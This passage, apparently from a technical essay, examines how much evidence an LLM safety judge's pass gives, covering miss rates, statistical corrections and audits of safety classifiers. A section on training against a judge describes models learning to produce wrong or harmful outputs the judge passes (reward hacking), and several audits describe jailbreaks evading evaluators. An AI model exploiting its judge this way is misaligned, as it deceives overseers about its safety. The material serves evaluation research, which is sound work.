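The example assumes a miss rate of 10%. A real developer has to estimate this rate from a validation set, and the number of unsafe examples in that set limits how strongly a pass can count as evidence of safety.

If the judge caught all *n* unsafe examples it was tested on, its estimated miss rate is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite, which is absurd. A judge with a true miss rate of *m* and independent errors catches all *n* examples with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A judge with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of catching them all.

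Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases of a side effect does not show that a drug never causes it, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. For a judge with *f* = 5%, a perfect score on 30 unsafe examples puts the upper limit on *m* at 10% and supports a ratio of 9.5. A perfect score on 300 supports a ratio of 95. Errors in *f* matter much less, because even if the judge never raised a false alarm, 1 − *f* would rise only from 0.95 to 1.

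The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for side effects by age and sex. If only 30 of the 300 unsafe examples are about children's doses, the developer can claim a ratio of 95 for health answers in general but only 9.5 for answers about children's doses, such as A.

Finding 300 unsafe answers can be expensive, because if 1% of answers are unsafe, physicians would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen ones. Developers can instead write unsafe examples or provoke the assistant into producing them. But the miss rate is then measured on those examples, which may be easier to recognise than the assistant's accidental mistakes.

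### A likelihood ratio from published labels

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *SARSteer* to calculate a ratio. SARSteer is a method for getting spoken-input models to refuse harmful requests. They measured its effect with a judge, built from the small language model Mistral-7B, that checks whether a response carries out a harmful request. They then had people label 500 of the responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdicts.

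| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 3 | 271 | 274 |
| **Judge flags** | 183 | 43 | 226 |
| **Total** | 186 | 314 | 500 |

The miss rate is 3/186, or 1.6%, and the false-alarm rate is 43/314, or 13.7%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 0.863 / 0.0161, or about 54. Lin and colleagues give the misses as 3/500, but that denominator includes the 314 safe responses, which the judge could not have missed.

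The ratio is imprecise because it depends on three misses. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from about 0.3%, which gives a ratio of about 260, to about 4.6%, which gives a ratio of about 19. For a safety argument 19 is the better figure, since one or two more misses would have changed the estimate considerably. With a ratio of 19, a pass lowers a 1% chance that the output is unsafe to about 0.05%, and a 50% chance to about 5%.

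The meaning of the ratio also depends on how Lin and colleagues drew the sample. They took responses from five audio models, each with and without SARSteer, and added responses to two kinds of automated attack on one of the models. They did not select responses by the judge's verdict, which would have distorted both error rates. But they chose the mixture deliberately, so its 37% share of unsafe responses is not the base rate of any real product. The ratio is an average over the mixture, and the judge may do better on some models and attacks than on others.

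The ratio is also specific to the task on which it was measured. In all 43 false alarms, the model first refused and then added harmless material about the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous. The judge mostly has to tell refusals from compliance, and doing that well gives little reason to expect it to detect a wrong dose in a helpful answer about paracetamol.

### When the judge has chosen the output

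All these ratios assume that the judge saw one output and returned one verdict. When the assistant redrafts an answer until the judge passes it, the ratio falls with every extra draft allowed. Suppose the drafts for a given question are either all safe or all unsafe, and the judge's errors are independent. With up to ten drafts, the judge passes a draft from an unsafe set about 65% of the time and from a safe set almost always, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 / 0.65, or 1.5.

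| Drafts allowed | Chance that an unsafe set yields a pass | Likelihood ratio | A 50% chance of "unsafe" falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 47% |

These figures assume that retrying does harm because the assistant gets some questions wrong every time, and that the judge's errors are independent from one draft to the next. If each draft is instead safe or unsafe independently of the others, the first draft to pass is as trustworthy as any single pass, and retrying does no harm. The judge's errors may also be less independent than the table assumes. A judge that always misses a particular mistake will pass the first draft that contains it, and a judge that always catches it will never pass such a draft, so further attempts change little.

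A log of the rejected drafts would help a great deal. If the drafts all have the same fault or all lack it, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18, in favour of safety. One flag followed by one pass has a combined ratio of 9.5 / 18, or about 0.53, so the parent should be more worried than before the judge saw anything, even though the answer on the screen has passed.

Selected passes are also likely to be weak evidence because drafts of one answer tend to resemble each other, while the outputs in a validation set usually differ greatly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) notes that a judge can agree well with the correct scores across many outputs and still be unable to rank similar candidates for the same input. In its experiments, a model converted 748 tables into text and revised each one eight times using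 a judge's feedback. The revisions included better versions, but the judge's scores did not identify them. The task did not involve safety, but a safe and an unsafe draft of answer A might also differ by a single digit.

### When a model has trained against the judge

Training can have the same effect on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, many of a model's outputs are scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. If a judge supplies the scores, training rewards unsafe outputs that the judge passes by mistake as well as safe ones.

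Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on school maths problems with undisputed answers. The judges saw each problem and a proposed solution but not the answer key. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. In one pairing, a 3-billion-parameter judge scored a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The judge initially accepted 26.5% of wrong solutions, so its acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.265, or about 3. After 100 to 150 training steps, it accepted 86% of wrong solutions. Even if it then accepted every correct solution, the ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.86, or about 1.2.

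The judge had not changed, but the model now wrote more wrong solutions that the judge accepted. On new problems, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the wrong solutions it accepted were fluent. In one, the model got every earlier step right and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Better judges deteriorated less, but even the strongest, with 7 billion parameters, went from accepting 16% of the small model's wrong solutions to accepting 47%, which lowered its ratio from 5 to at most about 2. All of Wang's judges were small by current standards and answered without reasoning first. Reasoning seems to reduce the problem but not solve it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports one set of experiments in which models were trained against judges with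 1.7 billion parameters, some of which reasoned first. A stronger reference judge rated the models lower as training went on, but the ratings fell less when the training judge reasoned. Wang summarises the whole study differently, saying that models trained against reasoning judges did well with the reference judge, but partly by producing adversarial outputs, which exploit a judge's weaknesses.

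Training against a safety judge can make the model safer while also making a pass weaker evidence of safety. Lee, Moon and colleagues trained a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable language model, against WildGuard, a safety classifier built on a language model. Another model, Qwen3Guard, labelled the responses. In one run, the share of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 3.1% to 55.2%, so the likelihood ratio of a confident pass fell from at most 32 to at most 1.8. Over the same period, harmful responses fell from 8.8% to 0.4% of all responses to harmful requests. These changes nearly cancelled out, with responses that were both harmful and confidently passed making up 0.27% of the total early in training and 0.21% later. A passed response was about as likely to be safe as before, but almost all of the reassurance now came from the model's lower base rate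 of harmful responses rather than from the pass.

The labels limit how much these figures can show. By the labels of a second model, gpt-oss, harmful responses that passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of the total during the same run instead of staying flat. Lee, Moon and colleagues had two people check 200 responses from runs that used Jev for training. Among the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, the two judged only 13.3% harmful, and they often disagreed. Wang's results do not have this weakness, though they are about arithmetic.

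The form of the reward also mattered. When Lee, Moon and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, the share of responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labeled harmful fell in all 11 runs. When they rounded the probability to "safe" or "unsafe", that share rose in both runs, from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. The increase was statistically significant only for medical and mental health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points, although by gpt-oss's labels there was no significant change for those requests.

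The health assistant's judge returns this kind of plain verdict. If the developer trained the assistant to earn passes, the original miss rate of 10% would no longer describe the judge's errors on the assistant's answers. Physicians would have to label new answers from the trained assistant, and *n* in the 3/*n* limit would count only the unsafe answers they found among those.

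## What many passes show about how often a system is unsafe

A developer who wants to claim that the health assistant is rarely unsafe can run the judge on thousands of answers. The simplest figure to report is the share that the judge flagged. In the running example, the judge flagged 585 of 10,000 answers, or 5.85%, although only 1% of the answers are unsafe. This figure is almost six times too high because most of the flags are false alarms. A judge that misses many unsafe answers and rarely raises a false alarm would give a figure that is too low.

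### Correcting the flagged share

Let *t* be the true share of unsafe answers and *p* the share that the judge flags. The flags consist of unsafe answers that the judge catches and safe answers that it flags by mistake:

p = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

In the example these are 0.9% and 4.95% of all answers, which add up to 5.85%. Solving for *t* gives

t = (p − f) / (1 − m − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for a language model's failure rate, and notes that it assumes the judge flags bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the difference between those two rates. For the health judge it is 0.85, so the correction gives 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%, which is the true failure rate.

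The trouble is that the developer has to subtract a large number, *f*, from another number only slightly larger. A small error in *f* then becomes a large error in *t*. Here is what the same 5.85% of flags would imply for different false-alarm rates, with *m* at 10%:

| True false-alarm rate | Unsafe share implied by 5.85% flagged |
|---|---|
| 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.4% |
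| 6.0% | below zero |

To know *f* to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 7,300 labelled safe answers, the *n* at which 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n) equals 0.005. Even then, *t* could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand answers, the margin would have to be about ten times narrower. That takes a hundred times as many labels, or about 730,000, so measuring rare harms with such a judge soon becomes impractical.

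Impossible results do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of how well the judge recognised non-existent items was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. Its judge decided whether pairs of review comments were similar and wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so any raw share below 3.2% becomes an estimate of zero. In a safety report, such a zero could easily be mistaken for a finding that nothing was unsafe, so it would be more honest to report an upper limit on *t*.

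### When the judge flags nothing

If there are no flags at all, the formula gives −f / (1 − m − f), which is zero at best. The developer can still work out an upper limit. Suppose the judge flags none of *N* answers drawn independently from normal use. By the rule of three, the flag rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Since *p* is at least t(1 − m), it follows that

t ≤ 3 / [N(1 − m)].

The false-alarm rate drops out, because false alarms could only have added flags. (The health judge could never produce this result while working properly. It would flag about 500 of 10,000 answers even if they were all safe, so a run with no flags would mean that something had broken.) For a judge with almost no false alarms, the limits after 10,000 answers without a flag are:

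| Miss rate | Upper limit on the unsafe share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.033% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |
| 100% | none |

When *m* is poorly known, the developer has to use the highest value consistent with the validation results. If the judge caught nine out of ten unsafe examples, its true catch rate could be as low as about 61%, which raises the limit on how often the system is unsafe from 0.033% to 0.05%. The limits on the catch rate and the unsafe rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they hold with at least 90% confidence. If the validation set contained no unsafe examples, *m* could be 100%, and the absence of flags is no evidence of how often the system is unsafe.

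Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a real case. They studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, with an automated gate that was supposed to stop bad conversations. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule of three limits the flag rate to 3%. Having caught none of the 23 defects, the gate could have a catch rate of at most about 13%. Even at 13% the limit on faulty conversations would be a useless 23%, and at 0% there is no limit. (This is a rough calculation, since one rate counts conversations and the other counts defects.)

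The judge did notice these problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form only had categories for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about faulty orders under brand voice. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy with dairy items already in the cart, and the judge filed this under brand voice too. The gate did not use the scores. It blocked a conversation only if the assistant crashed, failed to reply or broke a hard-coded rule. A developer should therefore measure *m* on the whole chain, from the answer to the action that the software takes.

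Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge's reported unsafe rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless there are independent human data. They are right about their gate and about any judge whose miss rate nobody has measured. If people have labelled unsafe examples and the judge catches most of them, those labels are the human data, and the limits in the table apply.

### An interval for the corrected rate

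Most judges flag something, and the developer then needs to report how uncertain the corrected rate is. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty from the judged answers with that from the validation set. If the validation set has *a* safe and *b* unsafe answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/a + t² m(1 − m)/b ] / (1 − m − f)².

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, with small adjustments that make it more reliable when there are few labels. With 10,000 judged answers, 1,000 labelled safe answers and 100 labelled unsafe ones, the health assistant's interval runs from 0 to about 2.6%. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about *f*, so running the judge on another million answers would hardly narrow the interval.

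Labels should therefore go where they reduce the variance most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of, for example, ten answers of each type, then using its error rates and the flagged share to calculate how to divide the remaining labels. For the health assistant, their shortcut gives about 9 unsafe answers for every 100 safe ones. The shortcut assumes a nearly perfect judge, for which the flagged share is close to the unsafe share. Minimising the variance directly gives only 1.4 unsafe answers per 100. Such a set suits an estimate of the overall rate but provides little information about the miss rate, which determines how much evidence a single pass provides. A developer who makes claims about both the overall rate and single passes needs more unsafe examples than either calculation gives.

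Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with *m* = 30% and *f* = 10%. For each of 21 true rates, they drew 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, and repeated this 10,000 times. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw share almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the task was to estimate how often people preferred each of six models. With a tenth of the votes as the validation set, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. When labels were scarce, the correction could also make the ranking of the models less accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw verdicts put the six models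 in the right order in 86% of trials and the corrected ones in only 46%. When 40% of the votes went into the validation set, the corrected verdicts gave the right order in 75% of trials and the raw ones in 61%.

A safety case usually needs only grounds for saying that the unsafe share is below some tolerable level, not an estimate of that share. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical test for this. The test converts the tolerable level into the share of answers the judge would flag at that level, then lowers that figure to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the health assistant's developer will tolerate 2% unsafe answers, which corresponds to 6.7% flagged. With 100 labelled unsafe answers, 1,000 labelled safe ones and 100,000 judged answers, the allowance lowers the cut-off to about 5.6%, so an assistant with 5.85% flagged fails. With 2,000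 labelled safe answers, the cut-off is 5.9% and the assistant just passes.

If physicians had labelled 1,000 random answers and found ten unsafe, the assistant would have passed without the judge. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which their test is more likely than human labels alone to approve a system that deserves it. Under these conditions, the judge has to be better when failures are rarer, though they warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures. Lee and colleagues give a similar condition for estimates, and by their formula the health judge would help only if between about 8% and 87% of answers were unsafe. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

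### Whether the error rates carry over

Lee and colleagues claim that the correction stays unbiased when the validation set differs from the answers in use. If so, a developer could label one set that is rich in unsafe examples and use it for months. The claim holds only if *m* and *f* are the same in both sets and only the unsafe share differs. Their simulation of a shift varied the share of correct answers in the validation set but kept the judge's error rates fixed, so it confirms the algebra but does not test this condition. They acknowledge in an appendix that the condition can fail if the length, style or type of text affects the judge.

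They justify the condition by saying that developers use the same judge and prompt for both sets. That isn't enough, because error rates also depend on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose the health judge wrongly flags 20% of safe answers about doses and 2% of all other safe answers. If one in six safe answers in the validation set is about doses, *f* is 5%. If the share in actual use is one in four, *f* is 6.5%, and a developer who still uses 5% will estimate that 2.7% of answers are unsafe when 1% are. If the share is one in nine, *f* is 4% and the estimate falls below zero. The low estimate is more dangerous, because nobody is likely to investigate a result that good.

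*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the condition on exam questions with known answers. Two judges graded the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. If the condition held, each judge's J would be about the same for both models. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points worse according to one judge and 22 points worse according to the other, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. The raw verdicts were less wrong, with Gemma appearing about 13 and 12 points worse.

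The maths questions are more worrying because the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the corrected scores put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval, but an interval that includes zero does not prove that the error rates match.

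These were small models answering exam questions, and comparing two models is harder than estimating one rate. The result is still relevant to the health assistant, because updating the assistant produces a different model even if the judge stays the same. The audits in the next section show how much safety judges' error rates change in practice.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, avoids the condition by using fresh labels, and the developer doesn't need to know *m* or *f*. People label a random sample of the answers in use. The developer measures the difference between the share the judge flags and the share people label unsafe in that sample, then uses it to correct the judge's flagged share for all answers. Suppose the judge flags 5.85% of all answers. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 58, while physicians find 10 unsafe. The judge overstates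 the rate by 4.8 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for all answers is 5.85% − 4.8% = 1.05%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the physicians' count and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's flagged share in all answers and in the sample:

t = (unsafe share in the sample) + λ × (flagged share in all answers − flagged share in the sample).

The value of λ depends on how informative the judge is, and is zero for a useless judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as the basic version and that, for any imperfect judge, the basic version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. In their test on Chatbot Arena votes, with a tenth of the votes labelled, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the basic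 version and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

Their formulas also show how little the health judge contributes. With 1,000 random answers labelled and unlimited judge verdicts, the approximate 95% margins around the true rate of 1% are:

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians' labels alone | ±0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.60 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.36 |
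| PPI++ | ±0.58 |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. The third, PPI++, does slightly better than ignoring it, with a λ of about 0.15, an improvement equivalent to about 150 extra labels. A million passes from this judge therefore improve the estimate of the assistant's unsafe rate about as much as a few more days of labeling by physicians would. The judge would help much more if its false-alarm rate were lower or if unsafe answers were more common.

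Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers in use. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the unsafe share differs between the two, so an old validation set rich in unsafe examples is unsuitable. Fiedler shows that if a developer reuses labels from another model, removing the bias requires setting λ to 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI++ can be inaccurate even with fresh labels. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8.

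For rare harms, a fresh random sample with PPI++ is a better basis for a claim about a rate than assuming that *m* and *f* have stayed the same. The developer can make sure that the sample is random, but cannot tell whether *m* and *f* have changed without labelling new answers.

### Letting the judge abstain

All the methods described so far accept every verdict and correct the total afterwards. Selective judging accepts only the verdicts that the judge seems sure of and sends the rest to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents such a system, with a statistical guarantee, for judging whether answers to factual questions are correct.

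The judge returns "true" or "false", and the system calculates the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities the judge assigned to the two words. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, it searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the second verdict if the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains if not.

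The thresholds come from a labelled validation set. For each pair of thresholds, the system counts how many verdicts it would have accepted and how many of those were wrong. It then calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the highest true error rate that would still give so few errors at least 5% of the time. With no errors, this is the rule of three. Suppose one pair accepts 500 verdicts, of which 40 are wrong. The observed error rate is 8%, but the limit is about 10.3%, so the pair misses a target of 10%. Among the pairs that meet the target, the system uses the one that accepts the most verdicts.

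Badshah and colleagues tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of 2,000 questions. Two models had answered the questions, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, also served as a judge. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations. With a target of 20%, the web search raised the share of one judge's verdicts that the system could accept from 7% to 82% on one set and from 5% to 74% on another. But at a target of 5%, no judge could give a verdict on more than 21% of the answers, or on more than 2% in the two hardest sets.

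The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **The thresholds are fixed in advance.** The system instead searches many pairs and keeps the best, which makes a lucky pair more likely. A correction for the search restores the guarantee but can be costly. In the two examples above, acceptance falls from 82% to 5% and from 74% to 30%. Badshah and colleagues regard the correction as too cautious and use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results, so those results show good average performance without a proven guarantee.
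- **The validation examples are independent draws from the same source as the answers in use.** A new task, a new judge or a new version of the assistant requires new labels. Changes on the web could also matter, though when they repeated the searches three months later the error rates stayed below the targets.
- **The labels are correct.** In the main experiments another language model produced them by comparing each answer with a reference answer. The limit therefore applies to disagreement with that model.

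The guarantee has another problem for safety because it covers both kinds of error together. Only 1% of the health answers are unsafe, so a judge that confidently passed every answer would meet a 5% error target without ever abstaining.

A developer could use the same method but count something different. One option is to limit the share of unsafe answers among accepted passes. The target would have to be far below the base rate of 1%. To show that fewer than one accepted pass in a thousand is unsafe, physicians would have to label about 3,000 of them and find none unsafe. The other option is to limit the miss rate itself, by counting how many labelled unsafe answers the judge passes with enough confidence for the system to accept. That needs fewer labels, but they must all be for unsafe answers of the kind the assistant produces in use.

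## Audits that compare safety judges with human labels

How much evidence of safety a pass provides depends mainly on the judge's miss rate, which a developer can measure only if people label some outputs. Researchers have published many comparisons of safety judges with human labels, but some provide little information about misses because of how the researchers chose the outputs to label.

### Accuracy near chance

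*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that safety judges do only slightly better than guessing when people attack a model. It tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench to four freely downloadable models, both unchanged and using four automated jailbreaking methods, which try to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. People rated the outputs from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves, and workers on the labelling platform Labelbox rated the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

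Of the 6,642 outputs, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless. The researchers compared the judges on a balanced subset of 2,746, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pairing of model and attack. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 50% for guessing. When the requests were unchanged, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's outputs and 58% of another's. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge and one of the models, the researchers calculated the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

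On a balanced set, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, where J is 1 − *m* − *f*, so 57% accuracy gives J = 0.14. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 + J/*m*. If a judge with that accuracy misses half of the harmful outputs, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which is almost no evidence of safety.

People labelled only outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, because most attacks fail and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the researchers' budget. This filter removed the plain refusals, which are the easiest outputs for a judge to pass correctly, and any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed.

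Suppose attacks produce 10,000 outputs. StrongREJECT flags 2,000 of them, half harmful and half harmless, and passes the other 8,000, which are all refusals. Another judge flags 640 of the harmful outputs and 500 of the harmless ones that StrongREJECT flagged, and passes all the refusals. Its accuracy is 57% on those 2,000 outputs and 91% on all 10,000. Its false-alarm rate is 50% on the 2,000 and 5.6% overall. The likelihood ratio of its pass, meaning how many times as likely a harmless output is to pass as a harmful one, is 1.4 on the 2,000 and 2.6 overall.

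The study is strong evidence about false alarms, since 78% of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless. It is much weaker evidence about passes, because nobody checked the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, and the other judges' misses are known only for harmful outputs that at least one judge could recognise. The near-chance accuracy also depends on the requests. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that were easiest for the judges, average accuracy rose to 70%.

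### Why checking passes finds few misses

Statisticians call this problem partial verification, meaning that a test's result determines which cases get a reference label. This is a natural mistake for developers, because flagged answers need attention anyway. In the health assistant's case, physicians who checked all 585 flagged answers would find 90 unsafe ones. They would learn that 15% of the flags were right but nothing about the miss rate, because all ten misses are among the 9,415 answers that the judge passed.

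To fix this, physicians could also check a random sample of passes. In a sample of 1,000, they should expect to find about one miss, so the estimate of *m* would depend heavily on luck.

| Misses found in 1,000 passes | Approximate chance | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 21% | 17% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 24% or more |

If the physicians find no unsafe answers in a thousand passes, up to 0.3% of all passes could still be unsafe by the rule of three. That is about 28 answers, which would mean a miss rate of 24%. The thousand labels would therefore support a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

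Labeling a set rich in unsafe answers is cheaper, but the developer must find those answers without using the judge's verdict, for example by picking questions that the assistant tends to get wrong.

### A clinical study that chose answers without the judge

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, July 2026) used a set of this kind to check a judge of clinical answers. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered clinical questions, many of which lacked important details. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment plan that the information did not justify. The main judge was GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

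Three physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. Their first two sets, of 120 and 90 answers, contained too few unsafe answers to measure how often the judges missed them. Afrasyab then chose 72 more answers by looking only at the question and the prompt. Some questions lacked details, and some prompts told the model to give a definite answer. The physicians could rate 66 of the 72, and a majority rated six unsafe. The judge flagged all six, but it also flagged 45% of the safe answers.

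With only six unsafe answers, the 95% interval allows a miss rate of up to 39%, at which a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. If one physician's vote is enough to make an answer unsafe, there were eight unsafe answers and the judge missed one. Seven of those eight came from prompts that ordered the model to commit to an answer. Such answers are probably more blatantly overconfident than a model's accidental mistakes, so the judge may miss more in ordinary use. Afrasyab avoided the bias caused by partial verification, but the set of answers may still be unrepresentative.

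The study was mainly designed to test a safer prompt, which asked the models to list the evidence they had and the evidence they lacked, and to avoid a definite answer if too much was missing. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the prompt reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 percentage points before rounding. With Claude Sonnet 5 judging the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the drop was 13.1 points.

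GPT-5.4-nano was much stricter than Sonnet. Of 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 and Sonnet alone flagged 15. Physicians reviewed 46 of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged and agreed with Sonnet on all of them. This result is based on two physicians' ratings, because Afrasyab excluded a third physician's ratings for that set. The third physician had called 88% of the answers unsafe, compared with 6% in an earlier set, and had given almost identical reasons for most of them.

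The error rates from the 72-answer set suggest that the measured gain overstates the improvement in safety. With *f* at 45% and no misses, the Rogan–Gladen correction converts a flagged rate of 49.3% into an unsafe rate of about 8%, but it converts 24.7% into a negative rate, which is impossible. The judge must therefore have raised fewer false alarms under the safer prompt, and some of the 24.7 points probably come from that. Both judges found an improvement, so the prompt did change the models' behaviour, but the size of the improvement depends on the judge. Afrasyab recommends relying on the direction of such results rather than on the exact rates.

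Sonnet agreed more closely with the physicians, but its miss rate is unknown because it scored only one of the unsafe answers in the 72-answer set.

### Miss rates in other audits

Some audits don't publish miss rates but give enough detail to put bounds on them. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations that users of the companion chatbot Replika had posted on Reddit. Each model classified each conversation as one of eight kinds of harm or as "no harm". On the 465 harmless conversations, false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 90%.

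Mistral Medium 3 had the highest false-alarm rate, passing only 48 of the 465 harmless conversations. But every conversation it passed was harmless (100% precision for "no harm"), so it passed none of the 1,658 harmful ones. By the rule of three, its miss rate is below 0.2%. Its passes were therefore some of the strongest evidence of safety.

For 16 of the 20 models, precision for "no harm" was below 80%, so more than one in five of their passes was a harmful conversation. Precision for "no harm" falls below 100% only when there are misses, though Ren and colleagues take the low precision as a sign of false alarms. Since 22% of the conversations were harmless, a precision below 80% means that the likelihood ratio of a pass was below about 14. The model with the fewest false alarms, a small version of Qwen3, chose the right category for only 53% of all the conversations. It could therefore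 have missed up to about 60% of the harmful ones, though some of its errors were probably confusions between kinds of harm.

These figures come from a filtered set too. At least four of six screening models had flagged every conversation, so the set excludes harmful conversations that three or more of them missed. The labels also depend partly on the judges, because the one annotator who labelled the conversations later revised the labels with access to the models' predictions.

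*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured how often automated evaluators miss successful jailbreaks. The researchers drew 600 outputs at random within groups and had people label each one as a successful jailbreak or not. A combination of three evaluators agreed with the labels on 89% of the outputs. It missed 11.4% of the successful jailbreaks about cyberattacks and 33% of those about biology, a difference that the overall figure does not show. The researchers later re-examined every output on which the evaluators and the labels disagreed. This can correct mistakes in the labels, but it can only raise the measured agreement unless the researchers also re-examine some of the outputs on which the two agreed.

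*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports better results. The best scoring system it tested, JADES, agreed with human labels on 92.3% of outputs in one set and 95.2% in another, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. These figures and the paper's F1 scores, which combine the precision of the flags with the share of harmful outputs caught, imply miss rates of about 9% and 8%. The second set contains no refusals, so the high accuracy there is not due to refusals being easy to judge.

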